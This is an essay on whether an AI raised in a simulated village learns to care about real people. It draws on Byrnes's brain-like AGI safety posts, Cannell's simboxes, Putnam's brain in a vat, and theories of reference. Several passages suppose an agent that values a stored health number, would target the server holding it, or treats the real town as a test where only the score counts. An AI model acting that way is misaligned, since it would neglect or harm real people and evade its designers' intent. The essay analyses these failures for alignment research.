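# Whether values learned in a simulation are about simulated beings or real ones

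## The question, the candidate answers and an example

An AI system can learn values from experience in a simulation. Suppose an AI learns to avoid harming the simulated people it lives among, and then starts work in a real town. Its value might cover the townspeople, because they are people too. Or it might concern only the figures the AI met in the simulation, or some quantity inside the program that ran it. The AI's behavior would look the same in all three cases until it arrived in the town.

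In philosophy, the *referent* of a concept is what the concept is about. Its *extension* is everything the concept correctly applies to, including cases its owner has never met. For example, someone who has seen forty swans has a concept that extends to swans he will never see. If the AI has met forty simulated villagers, does its concept of a person extend to anyone outside the program? This question is related to an old puzzle about a brain in a vat, whose every experience comes from a computer. Nobody has yet run the direct experiment, which would need an AI with human-like values that was raised entirely in a simulation.

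### A learning part and a built-in part

The question is most acute for "brain-like" AI, meaning future systems that learn and choose by roughly the same principles as the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has given the most detailed account of such systems. His series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* covers the safety of brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The third post, *Two subsystems* (2026), divides the brain into two parts.

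The larger part, which he calls the learning subsystem, takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex. It starts life with random settings and produces useless output, such as twitches, until experience tunes it. Among other things, it builds a *world model*, the learned part of an agent that represents its surroundings and predicts what happens next. Everything a person knows about debt, popularity or soy sauce is stored in the world model.

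The smaller part, the steering subsystem, consists of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and the genome lays it out in advance. It holds many specific rules (when cold, get goosebumps) and sends reward signals to the learning part. The rule that produces those signals, the *reward function*, scores what happens to an agent and so drives the agent's learning. Reward functions evolved in animals, and programmers write them for machines. Byrnes uses the reward function to explain how similar learning machinery can produce both humans and squirrels. The human brainstem might reward high social status and the squirrel's might reward burying nuts, though he warns that this is oversimplified.

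The steering part has no direct access to the concepts in the world model, so it relies on crude sensors of its own. For example, a mouse is born with an escape reaction that makes it run from hawks, but the circuit responsible detects only an expanding dark blob in the upper part of the visual field. The genome could not have wired this reaction to the mouse's learned concept of a bird, because that concept does not exist at birth and its eventual location among the neurons is unpredictable. Humans may have something similar for faces. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes cites some evidence for an inborn face detector that responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle.

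So a person learns to care about other people partly through signals from a mechanism that has no concept of a person. This process produces a *learned value*, an agent's acquired tendency to seek or avoid outcomes because they fall under a concept in its world model. A learned value can have a different object from the reward function behind it. For example, an adult can care about her sister even though the reward function that helped produce that care responded to blobs, among other cues.

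This picture is a disputed hypothesis about brains. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes counts computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly as probable allies and expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think that the cortex comes with inborn modules. No one has built a brain-like AGI. But the question about simulated people does not depend on the full theory, because it arises for any agent that combines a fixed scoring rule with a world model learned from experience. Byrnes expects the source code of brain-like AI to have a "reward function slot" where programmers can put whatever they want.

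Upbringing matters as well as reward, but in *Two paths forward*, a later post in the same series, Byrnes calls it a tempting mistake to think that raising an AI in a loving human family would be enough for safety. Jacob Cannell, in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), proposes raising brain-like agents in sealed simulated worlds, or *simboxes*, because a first test of a powerful AI in the real world could go disastrously wrong. The designers could watch how agents treat one another, change the design and run the world again, much as carmakers already test cars in simulation.

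### The village

The example is a simulated village with forty inhabitants. Each villager has a drawn figure, which walks, talks, winces and cries out. Each also has a health number between 0 and 100, which the program stores but never displays. When a cart runs over a villager's foot, the program lowers the number, the figure cries out, and the villager limps for a week.

An AI agent is trained in this village, where it sees the figures and hears their voices. Its reward function is one line of code that subtracts a point whenever any villager's health number drops. The simulation's author can write it this way because each villager's health is stored in memory. Evolution had no such record to use, so a brainstem has to infer injury from sights and sounds.

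After some years the agent steers carts around villagers and warns them about loose roof tiles, and it keeps doing so even when the designers switch the penalty off. It has learned a value. The designers then connect the same agent to a camera and a mechanical body and put it in the market square of a real town. The people there have no stored health numbers, so the old line of code has nothing to read. Anything that restrains the agent on its first morning must come from what it learned in the village.

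The example is deliberately harder than much of what Cannell has in mind. He mainly wants to test designs, and he allows for a final training run outside the simbox, where a new agent could learn about real people directly from them. But he also discusses agents that "graduate" from a simbox, and the village problem fully applies to them.

What, then, is the agent's value about? There are three main candidates.

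The learned value may be about *rendered entities*, meaning particular figures displayed in the simulation, picked out by how they look and behave there. On this reading the agent cares about the baker with the red apron and the boy who whistles, and about the look and sound of their distress. In the town it would not care about a stranger as such. It might care about a stranger who resembled a villager, but it would care just as much about a doll that resembled the villager as closely.

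The value may be about a *simulator feature*, something that exists only in the simulating program. The obvious candidate is the health number, since the penalty tracked it. An agent with this value would find nothing to protect in the market square. If it later learned where the computer running the village was, it might become very interested in that computer. The surest way to satisfy its value would be to hold all forty health numbers at 100 and do nothing about the villagers or their carts.

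Or the value may be about an *abstract kind*, a category defined without mention of any one world, such as beings that can be hurt. An agent with this value would steer around the townspeople from the first morning, and perhaps around their dogs. Cannell gives some reason to think such categories can be learned. He writes that intelligent agents are "defined without reference to any explicit physics", so the same concept can apply in a cartoon world and in ours. His claim is about intelligence, not the capacity to be hurt, and even if a world-neutral category exists, a given agent may not have learned it. But his claim does suggest that the hopeful answer is at least coherent.

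The candidates part company over quite ordinary events:

| Event after the move | Rendered entity | Simulator feature | Abstract kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyclist falls in the square and breaks his wrist | No concern, unless he resembles a villager | No concern | Concern |
| A shop window shows a recording of a villager crying out | Concern | No concern, since no number changes | No concern about the recording as such |
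| A technician lowers a villager's stored number, with no other effect | No concern | Concern | No concern, since nobody gets hurt |

A real agent might not fit one column. It could be averse to all three things to varying degrees, and its behaviour in the town would then be a blend.

### Why the village cannot settle it

Good conduct in the village, however long it lasts, can't show which candidate is correct. Let F stand for "a villager's figure shows an injury", N for "a health number drops", and K for "a being that can be hurt gets hurt", as the agent's world model classifies events. (Whether simulated villagers really can be hurt is a separate dispute. Cannell himself distinguishes background characters, which are mere products of the simulation engine, from agents that steer the world.) In the village, F, N and K are true at exactly the same moments. Suppose one agent is averse to F,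 another to N and a third to K, all equally strongly, and they share the same beliefs about what each action will lead to. If the first expects an action to produce two cases of F, the second expects it to produce two cases of N, and the third two cases of K. All three therefore rank every pair of actions alike and make the same choices, so watching them in the village for longer wouldn't help tell them apart.

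The designers can do better by deliberately breaking the pattern. They can have a villager act out an injury on a stage, so that the figure cries out but the number doesn't change. They can also let a tile fall on someone behind a wall, or redraw the whole population as triangles. If the agent ignores the actor and rushes to the wall, that is evidence against its value being purely about appearances.

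Such tests cannot rule out one rival answer, which is that the agent's value might be about beings that can be hurt *and that live in this world*, where "this world" is the village. Everything the designers can stage happens in the village, so the extra condition always holds and the tests cannot reveal it. Byrnes makes a more general version of this point against relying on simboxes. They will differ from reality in many ways, and any of those differences could mean that the same training gives an aligned AI in the simbox and a misaligned one outside. He still thinks simbox tests are an excellent idea, as an extra layer of protection on top of a theory that explains why the agent should turn out well. Cannell replied that the shift is mild. He argues that people born in the year 2000 are about as decent as people born in the year 0, despite everything that changed in between, and that a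 good alignment method should be at least as robust. This comparison does not fully support his claim for the village agent, because babies in both years learned to care from the same sort of examples, flesh-and-blood people, whereas the agent loses all of its examples at once.

The designers could instead try to look inside the agent. Cannell expects human judges to inspect agents' thoughts directly. Byrnes doubts that inspection can achieve much by itself, since a world model may have millions of unlabelled entries and keeps changing as the agent learns. In the village, even if the judges found an internal signal that activates whenever a villager gets hurt, F, N and K would all be true each time. The judges couldn't tell which of the three the signal tracks unless they could also see how the agent would apply the concept elsewhere.

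### Four ways for care to fail

Suppose that on the first morning a man lies injured on the pavement and the agent steps over him. There are four possible explanations, and the most obvious is that the agent never cared about people, only about simulated villagers.

The first is a failure of *coverage*, in which the agent's concept does not extend to the man. The agent may see that he is in pain and predict that he will cry out if someone treads on his hand, but this does not engage the value, which is about something else. More facts about him will not help, because the agent is not missing any. The rendered-entity candidate, the simulator-feature candidate and the value restricted to the village all predict this failure.

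In a failure of *recognition*, the concept does cover the man, but the agent does not see that it applies to him. Cannell says that agents born in a simulation will have senses tuned to its physics, and that one from a cartoon world "would only be able to see a cartoon reality". Such an agent might see a man in a wet coat under a street lamp as a heap of unfamiliar texture. This failure could be temporary. Cannell also stresses that brain-like learning is flexible enough for modules that normally handle vision to take up echolocation instead. An agent that flexible might learn to see townspeople within weeks, though it could do a lot of damage before then.

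The agent may also recognise the man and care about him, only less than it cared about the villagers. This is a failure of *weight*, and it is common in humans, since most people do more for a neighbour than for a stranger abroad. Cannell holds that empathy depends on familiarity with a particular character. If he is right, an agent that knew forty villagers for years might well care less about a stranger. The difference is easy to miss because the agent will still call an ambulance when it gives up nothing by doing so. To detect it, a test has to include cases where helping means giving up something else the agent wants.

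The last possibility is *mistaken context*, in which the agent believes that the real town is another simulation. Cannell says his cartoon agent would have no more reason to accept our world as real than we would have to accept one with four spatial dimensions. He means this as reassurance that agents will not see through their simbox, but it also implies that an agent that leaves one may not accept the real world as real. This belief need not weaken the agent's care, since it looked after the villagers even though they were simulated. The belief becomes harmful when combined with others, for instance that injured people come back unharmed in the next run, or that the whole scene is a test in which only the score counts. An agent can hold such beliefs only if it has some idea of what a simulation is. Cannell would keep that idea out of the simbox, but the agent would soon acquire it in a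 real town with computers in every shop. Byrnes singles out this transition, from agents that have no concept of computation to agents that have one, as "fraught with danger" and risky to rehearse inside a simbox.

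## Philosophical theories of what a simulation-raised mind refers to

Philosophers were debating what a mind raised on computer-generated experience could think about long before Cannell proposed his simboxes. Much of the debate starts from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), in which Hilary Putnam wanted to answer the sceptic who asks how we know that our whole lives are not an illusion. Part of his answer is a claim about reference. If that claim is right, an agent that has spent its life in the village may never have had a thought about a real person.

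### Putnam's argument

Putnam argues that looking like something is not enough to be about it. If an ant crawling across sand happens to leave a track that looks like Winston Churchill, it has not drawn Churchill, because it has never had any connection with him. Putnam adds that a term refers to an object only if the two have an appropriate causal connection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls a causal constraint. This is a minimum requirement, and it does not specify which connections count as appropriate.

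The brains in Putnam's story have spent their entire existence in vats of nutrients, and a computer gives them the experiences of ordinary people with bodies. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose we are brains in vats.
2. Then our word "brain" does not refer to brains and our word "vat" does not refer to vats, because we lack the right causal contact with either.
3. So when we say "we are brains in a vat" we mean something else, perhaps that we are brains in a vat *within the illusion*. That is false, since within the illusion we have bodies and walk around.
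4. So if we are brains in vats, our sentence "we are brains in a vat" is false.

The vat-dweller does have contact with one brain, its own, but this doesn't undermine step 2. That brain causes everything the vat-dweller says, including the word "soup", so this connection can't be what makes the word "brain" about brains.

The main support for step 2 comes from another of Putnam's thought experiments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* sets out in detail. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that its lakes and taps contain a different compound, XYZ, which looks and behaves like water. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew this chemistry. Putnam judges that the word "water" nevertheless referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Speakers on the two planets could be internally identical, so the difference must come from their surroundings.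 The view that reference depends partly on a speaker's surroundings is called *externalism*. A vat-dweller is related to trees roughly as someone on Twin Earth is related to H2O.

Step 3 is easier to challenge. Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, thought that a vat-dweller's sentences would be about the computer's electronic impulses. If so, the vat-dweller's sentence "we are brains in a vat" would be true whenever the impulses were in a certain state, which they might be. Thorpe and Wright, in *Putnam's Proof Revisited*, avoid this problem with a shorter argument: if you were a lifelong brain in a vat, you could not refer to brains in vats, but you can refer to them, so you are not one. This version works without specifying what a vat-dweller's words do mean. Critics reply that you cannot be confident that you can refer to brains in vats without already assuming that you are not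 one.

That dispute doesn't matter for the village, because the designers are outside the simulation and know what it is, so nobody has to prove anything from the inside. They need only the claim about what a lifelong inhabitant can refer to. The philosopher Thomas Nagel complained that this claim leaves a brain in a vat worse off than the sceptic did, because it can't even think the truth about its situation. The village agent would likewise be unable to wonder whether there were people outside.

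### What "tree" could mean in a vat

Putnam suggested that when a brain in a vat uses the word "tree", it might be referring to trees in the image, to the electrical impulses that cause tree experiences, or to the features of the program responsible for those impulses.

Trees in the image correspond to the rendered entities of the village, such as the baker with the red apron. The program features correspond to the simulator feature, but not quite to the health number. If a collision with a cart directly triggers the villager's cry, the number doesn't affect anything the agent sees or hears, and the routine that handles collisions is a better candidate. The number still affects the agent, but through the penalty. It is therefore a candidate only if a reward signal counts as an appropriate connection, which Putnam did not need to settle because he was thinking about perception and speech.

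None of the candidates for the village corresponds to the electrical impulses. An agent that valued something about its own incoming signals would at least have something to care about in the town, because its camera sends signals too. It might pull a child out of the road to prevent an unwelcome burst of input, but it could also prevent that input by turning the camera to the wall.

None of Putnam's three options includes real trees, but that doesn't necessarily put the abstract kind out of reach for designers. The causal constraint is most plausible for particular sorts of physical things, such as trees. It is less plausible for concepts like being mistaken or wanting something, since a vat-dweller makes mistakes and wants things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thorpe and Wright think that one can describe a predicament like the vat-dweller's using only logical and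 evaluative concepts, some concepts to do with meaning, and the concept of ourselves as thinkers. If those are available in a vat, an agent there might draw on its own case to form the idea of a being that can be hurt. But this works only if the agent can itself be hurt, which is a lot to assume about a program that steers carts.

There is also the possibility that a vat-dweller's words refer to nothing at all. Some externalists think that a term like "cat" presupposes a hidden nature that all cats share, so that if there were no such nature the term would apply to nothing. Putnam himself disagreed. If cats turned out to be automata, he argued, "cat" would still be true of them. On his view, an agent that learned that the villagers were software would have learned something surprising about the people it knew. On the rival view, it might have to conclude that it had never known any. (David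 Chalmers's view that virtual objects are real objects made of data is a different claim, about the villagers and not about the agent's concept.)

### Designers who knew real people

Putnam stipulated that the machinery tending his brains in a vat came about by "cosmic chance or coincidence", with no scientist running it. This matters because in the usual story a scientist does run the vat, and the brain could presumably borrow words from the scientist, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Its word "tree" would then refer to real trees.

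A training simulator is much closer to the usual case. People who have known other people all their lives draw the villagers, write their habits and decide how long a crushed foot takes to heal. So a causal chain runs from real people to the agent, though it may not be the appropriate kind for reference.

Putnam considers a similar chain in the same book, where he imagines a machine that can converse about apples but has no senses or limbs. The machine has some connection with apples, since its programmers have seen and eaten them. Putnam thinks this connection is much too weak for reference, because the machine would go on talking about apples exactly as before if every apple vanished.

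One objection to his view is that externalists usually allow contact to be remote, as Thorpe and Wright note, so it can run through earlier speakers of the language. We can talk about Aristotle even though nobody alive has met him. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use the example of enriched uranium: most people have never been near any, but they can still think about it. Another objection is that the villagers depend in great detail on what real people are like, so if humans had three legs, the designers would have drawn villagers with three legs.

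But in the cases of Aristotle and uranium, the remote contact depends on words. A pupil who picks up the name "Aristotle" adopts the teacher's way of using it, whereas an agent that only watches figures isn't adopting anyone's use of a word. Causal chains are also too easy to find. As Coelho Mollo and Millière say, every effect carries information about its cause, so a bare causal link cannot be enough. The villagers carry information about human beings, but also about the graphics hardware and the designers' taste in clothing, and we would still need a reason why the agent's concept should refer to the humans rather than to these other causes.

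A defender might argue that the villagers represent people as a portrait represents its sitter, because the designers made them to be like people. This is a fair point about the villagers, but it doesn't follow that the agent's concept is about whatever they portray. A toddler's love of a cartoon mouse need not be a love of mice. Similarly, if a designer had modelled the baker on her brother-in-law, it would be odd to say that the agent had been fond of her brother-in-law.

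So Putnam's verdict seems right for an agent without language. The designers' knowledge explains why the villagers resemble real people, and this resemblance may let the agent recognise people later, but neither makes the agent's concept refer to real people before then. Putnam's objection to the apple machine no longer applies once the agent leaves the simulation and has a camera in the market square, because it will then notice if everyone disappears.

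### Fit, function and error

Other theories of reference do not start from causal contact. On a *descriptive* account, a concept refers to whatever best fits its owner's beliefs. The village agent believes that people walk, talk, make plans, keep out of the way of carts and cry out when something hits them. The townspeople do all of this, so they fit. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends a related structural view, on which a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other internal states. On this view, if an agent's concept of a person were connected to pain, plans and promises in the same way as ours, it would share much of our concept's meaning.

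But the thing that fits someone's beliefs is not always what their word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who knows of the mathematician Peano only through the false sentence that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel is the man who fits Luke's belief, but when Luke repeats the sentence he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano. The village example raises two more difficulties. First, the agent also believes that people live near the well and never leave, and the theory needs a rule for whether those beliefs count. Second, a description is made of concepts that need referents of their own. If the agent's concept of hurting is about a collision routine, then the description "a being that can be hurt" has the same problem. A structuralist can reply that the whole web of concepts is matched to the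 world at once. In that case any world with the right pattern fits, and the agent's concept covers both villagers and townspeople.

*Teleosemantics* is the view that what a state represents depends on its function, meaning what evolution, learning or design selected it to do. Hearts, the usual comparison, pump blood and make noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping is how past hearts kept animals alive. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, functions explain how representation can go wrong, which a bare causal link can't do. For example, some neurons have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent when an optical illusion makes them fire without an edge.

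Teleosemanticists disagree about which function determines what a mental state represents, and their standard example is a frog that snaps at flies. Karen Neander holds that the frog represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what its visual system evolved to respond to. Ruth Millikan holds that it represents food, because snapping helped past frogs only when they got food. Fred Dretske looked at learning within a lifetime, where an internal state gains control of behaviour because of what it indicates.

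Their disagreement carries over to the village almost exactly. Neander's approach suggests that the agent's alarm state represents the look and sound of injury. Millikan's leads to a less comfortable answer. The agent's caution paid off in training when, and only when, it kept health numbers from dropping, so this is what explains why training preserved the state. On this reading the state is about the numbers. Dretske's approach does not decide, because in the village the state indicated the look, the number and any actual hurt equally well. (Nelson Goodman's riddle about which patterns a learner should project from past cases to new ones is a close relative.)

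The designers can change this by how they choose among agents. Suppose they raise twenty agents in twenty villages and keep only the ones that seem to care about people. This is also a selection process, but its standard is apparent care rather than the health number. They would keep an agent that rushed to a victim behind a wall and ignored an actor on a stage. The designers still judge by what happens to simulated figures, so it is unclear whether their hopes for real people are part of the function. They may be if intentions count, as they do when we say that an unused corkscrew is for opening wine bottles.

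Jerry Fodor called the underlying difficulty the *disjunction problem*. Suppose someone sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". If the concept refers to whatever triggers it, then it refers to horses or cows-on-dark-nights, and the person has made no mistake. The same problem arises when a real man falls over in the square and triggers the concept of a person that an agent learned in a simulation. A theory of reference has to settle whether the agent has applied its concept correctly or mistaken the man for the kind of simulated being the concept refers to.

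Fodor's solution is *asymmetric dependence*. Cows trigger "horse" only because horses do. If horses stopped triggering it, cows would stop too, but if cows stopped, horses would still trigger it. So the concept is about horses. For the village agent, the answer depends on how it recognises people. If townspeople trigger the concept only by reminding the agent of villagers, they count as errors and the concept is about villagers. But if a single detector for upright, talking, wincing things responds to both, neither connection depends on the other. The concept is then about anything that fits that description, including things that aren't people, such as shop mannequins with loudspeakers.

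Fodor meant dependence among the agent's present dispositions, not the order in which it acquired them. The fact that the agent encountered the villagers first therefore does not determine what it refers to, just as a child who learns "horse" from picture books need not go on thinking about pictures. Designers can test present dispositions by experiment. For example, they could disable the agent's recognition of villagers and see whether it still recognizes photographed people.

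### Words borrowed from human speakers

Learning human language changes what the agent's words can refer to. Putnam observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet their word "elm" still refers to elms. This is partly because of *deference*: ordinary speakers use "elm" for whichever trees the experts call elms. It is also because the community's use of the word traces back to elms.

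Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models, which learn from text by predicting what comes next. They argue that the strings of symbols in that text have histories that can connect them to the world, in response to the usual worry that a model trained only on symbols has no such connection. Luke could refer to Peano after reading one sentence, and a model trained on the same sentence has inputs with the same history. They do not claim to have shown that the model's words refer, only that if the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, its word refers to him despite its lack of experience.

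They end with a case that closely resembles the village. Izzy spends his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. He learns to use it competently. They expect most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. By the same reasoning, an agent raised in isolation could refer to real people if it had learned the word "person" from human writing.

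A language model may not be enough like Izzy. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) contains the objection that borrowing a word requires an intention. According to Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, a speaker has to intend to use the word as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that something like this may be necessary, but they say the intention must be modest and implicit, because small children refer successfully without thinking about linguistic communities. They leave open whether models have even that kind of intention. They say that Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Lederman and Mahowald deny that models belong to our speech community, but hold that their words refer anyway, because the models are causally sensitive to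 whether their data is intelligible. They even argue that n-gram models, which do little more than count short sequences of words, produce meaningful text.

If reference is that easy to achieve, it may not help the designers of the village much. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a similar worry, that an appeal to history alone makes reference look too thin, like a mere link from an output back through the training data to some object. An agent could have such a link to an object and still have no use for the object.

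Coelho Mollo and Millière require more than a causal connection to the world. Training must also select an internal state *because* it carries information about the world. Developers often tune a model on human preferences after training it to predict the next word, and if the human judges prefer accurate answers, the tuning favours internal states that track the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone can be enough in limited domains, even though it looks like a task about text. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello but developed an internal record of the board. When researchers changed a tile from "yours" to "mine" in that record, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position.

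Othello-GPT is a precedent for the abstract kind. A position in Othello is the same position in wood, on a screen or in a list of moves, so the model cannot have learned about the wrong world. But Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that games are special, because their rules define exactly which things exist and what counts as success. No comparable rules define a person. Mandelkern and Linzen also mention the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who argues that externalism secures reference for chatbots but not for bare language models. If the difference lies in what each system is for, as a teleosemanticist would expect, then to refer to real people the village agent would need both human text and work that concerned them.

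Suppose now that the agent already speaks English when it arrives in the village. It sees the baker wince and thinks "that person is hurt". Given the agent's history, its word "person" refers to people like us, so the thought is either mistaken or a loose way of talking, as when someone points at a photograph and says "that's my aunt". The penalty that follows may train an aversion to *people getting hurt*, in the sense of the English words, or it may instead strengthen a visual category that the agent formed in the village and merely labels "person". Both the English concept and the visual category were active whenever a number dropped. Human language therefore gives the agent a concept with the right referent, but the value may not attach to that concept.

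| Account | What fixes the referent | Agent without human words | Agent with human words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal constraint | Contact, direct or through others | Figures, impulses or program features | Real people, through the history of the word |
| Descriptive or structural | Best fit with beliefs or conceptual role | Villagers and townspeople, unless village details count | The same, with more human beliefs to fit |
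| Teleosemantic | What selection favoured the state for | The look of injury, or the health number | Real people, if some training rewarded tracking them |
| Asymmetric dependence | The connection on which others depend | Villagers, or anything that looks and acts human | The same test, with words as one more trigger |
| Deference | How other speakers use the word | No verdict, as there is nobody to defer to | Real people, if the agent follows human usage |

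The conclusion that deference leaves the agent's concepts referring to nothing assumes that the villagers are silent or speak an invented language. But the villagers talk, and if their designers wrote the lines in English, the agent could learn human words inside the simulation. The scriptwriter can pass on what those words refer to, even though the simulated baker who speaks them has no reference of his own. Letting people write the dialogue may therefore be the simplest way for designers to get a concept of real people into a simulated world.

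### After the move

The agent's concepts may change after it leaves the village. Philosophers call this *slow switching*, after cases Tyler Burge described in 1988. Somebody moves a sleeping man from Earth to Twin Earth, and he never finds out. On his first day, he points at a glass of XYZ and calls it water. His word still refers to H2O, so he is wrong. But after years of drinking XYZ and talking about it with his neighbours, it becomes natural to say that his word refers to XYZ and that he is now right.

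According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if someone moved your brain into a vat last night, your thoughts would keep their old contents for at least several days, and perhaps for much longer. The village agent moves in the opposite direction, from a simulation to the real world. By parity, its concept of a person should at first refer to whatever it referred to in the village, and come to include the townspeople only later. This delay is a problem for anyone worried about the man on the pavement, because the agent's concept of a person may not include him at first.

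The thought experiments don't specify how long the switch would take, and nobody has a way to measure it, but different theories suggest different timescales. If reference depends on causal contact, the concept should switch as the agent fills its memory with townspeople. If it depends on function, the concept should switch as training reshapes the agent, which might be quick. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", a model that has never seen any data but whose random starting values happen to match those of a fully trained model. They say its outputs refer to nothing because it has no history, though even brief fine-tuning would begin to give it one. The same reasoning implies that if the designers freeze everything the agent has learned before they give it a body, its concept may never switch, however long it lives in the town.

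The agent's concept may not switch the way the man's does on Twin Earth. His switches because he doesn't notice the difference and keeps calling XYZ "water" until the word refers to XYZ. Real words have switched in a similar way. According to an example made famous by the philosopher Gareth Evans, "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island because Europeans misapplied it. If the agent applies its old concept to the townspeople from the start, the concept could switch like this, and the agent's concern would move with it, since its value attaches to that concept. But if the agent finds the townspeople strange, with their pores and their wet coats, and forms a new concept for them, nothing would make the old one switch. The value would stay with the villagers even after years in the town.

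Paul Boghossian, who developed Burge's cases, also argued that someone who has switched may combine an old memory with a new belief, and use the same word for two different things without realising it. The reasoning then seems valid to that person but isn't. For example, the village agent remembers that people with crushed feet walk normally after a week, so when it sees a person with a crushed foot, it concludes that he needs no help.

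### Whether the referent predicts whom the agent protects

A designer might object that she wants to know whether the agent will help the injured man, and a theory of reference may not tell her. Coelho Mollo and Millière's Swamp LLM has the same parameters as the trained model, so it responds to every input in the same way, yet they hold that only the trained model refers.

Two agents could have identical parameters even if one grew up in a simulated village and the other in a real village where its camera happened to deliver exactly the same signals. According to an externalist, the first agent's concept of a person is about figures or program features, while the second agent's is about people. But if each were placed in the same market square, with a man lying on the ground, they would receive the same input, compute the same result and make the same movement, so either both would help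 him or both would step over him.

The objection succeeds as far as that morning goes. An agent's actions depend on its internal states and input, and the history behind those states has no further influence. Someone could say that reference still matters for deciding whether the agent has made a *mistake*, but this doesn't help the man on the pavement.

A better reply is that the two agents can behave differently once they learn more. Suppose each cares about the beings it grew up with, whatever those beings really were, and about anything else of the same kind. Each investigates its past. One finds a computer and forty stored health numbers, and the other finds a parish register. They started with the same dispositions, but those dispositions can now lead to different behaviour because the facts about their pasts differ. Putnam's speakers of 1750 were in the same position. Nothing they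 did distinguished H2O from XYZ, but they were disposed to defer to chemists, so their behaviour diverged once there were chemists to defer to.

The reply is limited because not every agent need be like that. An agent might care about anything that walks, talks and winces, whatever produces that behavior. Finding the computer would then change nothing, and an externalist's verdict about the agent's concept would never show in its conduct. The designers should therefore try to find out how the agent would respond to discovering that the villagers were software. An agent interested in the villagers' underlying nature, as a chemist is with samples of water, could help everyone in the square for a year and stop when it found the server. It could also decide that the townspeople had been the real people all along and the villagers were copies.

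## Whether simulated people belong to the same kind as real people

The village agent's conclusion on finding the server should depend partly on what the villagers were. If the baker was a person running on a computer, the agent learned its concept of a person from real examples, and the man on the pavement is another one. If she was a script that moved a drawing, the agent learned the concept from imitations, as someone might learn "duck" from decoys on a pond. Good decoys would let him recognise real ducks later, but if he cares about whatever was actually on the pond, he cares about decoys rather than ducks.

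### When a virtual thing is the real thing

In *The Virtual and the Real*, David Chalmers (2017) argues for *virtual realism*, the position that virtual objects are real digital objects. Fraser (2024) explains in *The Social Reality of Virtual Worlds* that a digital object is roughly a data structure, an array of bits that exist physically as high or low voltages in a computer. Chalmers's main argument is that virtual objects seem to causally affect one another and their users, and only digital objects have those powers, so virtual objects are digital objects. For example, when a virtual cart knocks over a virtual stall, something in the computer really changes something else.

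This does not make the virtual cart a cart. Chalmers's later book *Reality+* (2022), as Koch sets out in *Chalmers on virtual reality*, lists five marks of reality: existing, having causal powers, being independent of anyone's mind, being roughly as we believe it to be, and being a genuine member of its kind. A fake Rolex exists and can scratch a table, but it isn't a Rolex. Chalmers concedes that, for a visitor to a virtual world, most virtual objects also aren't genuine members of their kinds. So the baker could be real in the first four ways and still not be a real *person*.

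His test for the fifth mark concerns organisation, meaning how a thing's parts affect one another and respond to what happens. A virtual X is a real X if being an X depends only on organisation and not on material. It helps to split this into two conditions:

1. Anything with the same organisation as an X is itself an X.
2. This particular virtual X has that organisation.

A virtual calculator meets both conditions. When someone enters 7 × 8, it passes through internal states that correspond to a desk calculator's and displays 56, as the desk calculator would. If the user had entered 7 × 9, it would have displayed 63. A film of a calculator doesn't count because it would show the same thing whatever the user entered. In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers requires anything that computes to have a structure that covers what would have happened as well as what did. A virtual calculator does calculate,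 since calculating requires nothing more.

A virtual car can fully meet the second condition, but it fails the first. Suppose a program copies every part of a car, so that the pedal raises the fuel flow, the fuel flow raises the engine speed, and the engine speed changes the car's position. The driver stays in her living room however long she holds the pedal down. A real car carries physical bodies over physical ground, and the virtual car does not, even though the two share all of their internal organisation. Adding more detail to the simulation, such as a road and passengers, would not help, because those would be virtual too.

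Lifelong inhabitants are an exception. Koch reports that if we had always lived in a simulation, Chalmers would count the digital cars in our streets as genuine, because they would be what we had always meant by "car". Chalmers treats such a world much as externalists treat Twin Earth. The village agent is a lifelong inhabitant until it leaves, so by its own standard the village's carts are genuine and its people may be too. But by that standard the carts in the real town are fake, and the townspeople may be too. Kinds that depend only on organisation avoid this problem. For example, calculators in both places count as calculators, wherever the speaker learned the word. So if being a person depends only on organisation, it is the sort of abstract kind the designers hoped for.

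### Persons, pain and harm

Chalmers thinks experience depends only on organisation. SelfAwarePatterns' *Chalmers’ theory of consciousness* (2019) quotes his principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. If a silicon chip replaced each neuron in a brain and the chips interacted just as the neurons had, the silicon brain would feel what the original felt. On this view, pain meets the first condition. Chalmers also holds that simulated beings can in principle matter morally as much as humans do, provided they are conscious, even if they have no emotions.

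The scripted baker, who is only a drawing moved by a few routines, fails the second condition. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, shows how simple a virtual event can be. In a tutorial for the Unity game engine, whether a laser hits its target depends on two yes-or-no values: whether the player has pressed the button and whether the target is in the player's line of sight. No light is simulated. The crushing of the baker's foot is about as simple. Chalmers's principle does not prove that she feels nothing, because it is only the claim that the same organisation is *enough* for the same experience. But it gives no reason to think that she feels anything.

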